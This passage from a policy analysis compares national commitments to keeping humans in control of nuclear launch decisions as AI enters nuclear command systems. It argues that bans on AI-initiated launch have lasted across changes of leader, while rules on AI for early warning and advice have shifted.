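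| Country | Broadest public commitment | Does it cover information given to leaders? | Change of leader or ruling party since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 statement and posture review | Yes, but current support for it is unclear | Yes, in January 2025 |
| Britain | 2022 statement | Yes | Yes, in July 2024 |
| France | 2022 statement | Yes | No change of president |
| China | 2024 statement with Biden | No | No |
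| Russia | No formal pledge | – | – |

Russia's silence weakens any claim that nuclear command everywhere has settled into tolerating AI risk. Moscow might accept the risk, be unwilling to promise Washington anything, or already follow a strict rule that it keeps secret.

### Why some promises lasted

One possible explanation for section 1638's survival is that it is a statute. The same president approved it and the October 2024 framework within about two months of each other. The framework was more specific, but Trump was able to end it with a single sentence 19 months later, whereas he could not repeal section 1638 alone. No serious attempt at repeal is on record, so this comparison is better evidence of how easily a president can remove an executive rule than of how well the law would withstand a determined opponent. A president could also leave section 1638 in force and interpret it loosely,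 because it sets no penalty and requires no test.

Military practice probably protects the launch decision better than any of these documents. The procedures crews use to confirm orders, and the surety standards behind them, are much older than the debate about AI. Automating launch would mean changing equipment, training and orders across the whole force. Practice does not protect early warning in the same way, because the established habit there is to merge more and more data by computer.

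Leaders also have a personal interest in the prohibition. A president gains little from letting software start a nuclear war without presidential approval, and a rival's promise not to allow this is useful even if nobody can verify it. This may explain why Trump, who discarded much of Biden's AI policy, strongly emphasized the chain of command. Not every government shares this interest to the same degree. As Perimetr shows, a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may value guaranteed retaliation more.

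Vagueness also helped. The Biden–Xi statement required neither country to dismantle a system, admit inspectors or disclose a test, so neither has had to give anything up to keep it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn this broad political principle into operational safeguards if human launch authority is to mean anything. Such safeguards would be harder to agree on and easier to break. For instance, if Washington and Beijing promised that two people would check every AI-generated warning against raw sensor data, either government might later want to drop the rule to save a minute.

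The cases are too few to weigh these causes precisely. All four give reason to expect that a ban on launch by AI would last, but little reason to expect the same of limits on using AI for warning or advice.

### What continuity is evidence of

If governments had accepted the risk from AI in NC3, their documents would show some sign that officials had considered the risk of using AI for warning, planning and advice and decided to bear it. The rules for these functions should also have stayed fairly steady from one administration to the next. If governments had agreed only that AI must not launch nuclear weapons, the launch rule should have stayed steady while the other rules changed or never appeared.

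The record fits the second account better. Biden, Xi, Congress, and the senators of both parties who wrote the 2027 draft all endorsed human control over launch in some form. The promise about "informing" decisions entered American policy in 2022, was dropped from an international declaration in 2023, returned in the 2024 framework and was removed from it in 2026. The two houses of Congress now disagree about how to regulate planning.

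A supporter of standing acceptance could answer that conduct matters more than wording. Strategic Command pursued AI for decision support under both presidents, and Congress endorsed AI in early-warning networks in the same section that set out its safeguards. Neither administration halted this work because of the risk. This continuity supports premise 2 of the original argument, that governments know about nuclear risk and carry on.

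Support across administrations does not show that they have accepted the risk as a standing condition, for two reasons. First, officials who think a tool will make warning safer expect to bear less risk and have not agreed to bear more. Congress made this a condition of its endorsement when it asked for care that AI not increase the risk to strategic assets. Second, the support is for particular uses over a few years, during which the technology changed a great deal. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to review its directive on autonomous weapons annually because AI capabilities are "rapidly evolving", and directs agencies to do the same with their other guidance on AI. A yearly review may turn out to be a formality, but an administration that had accepted the risk however the technology changed would have had no reason to order one.
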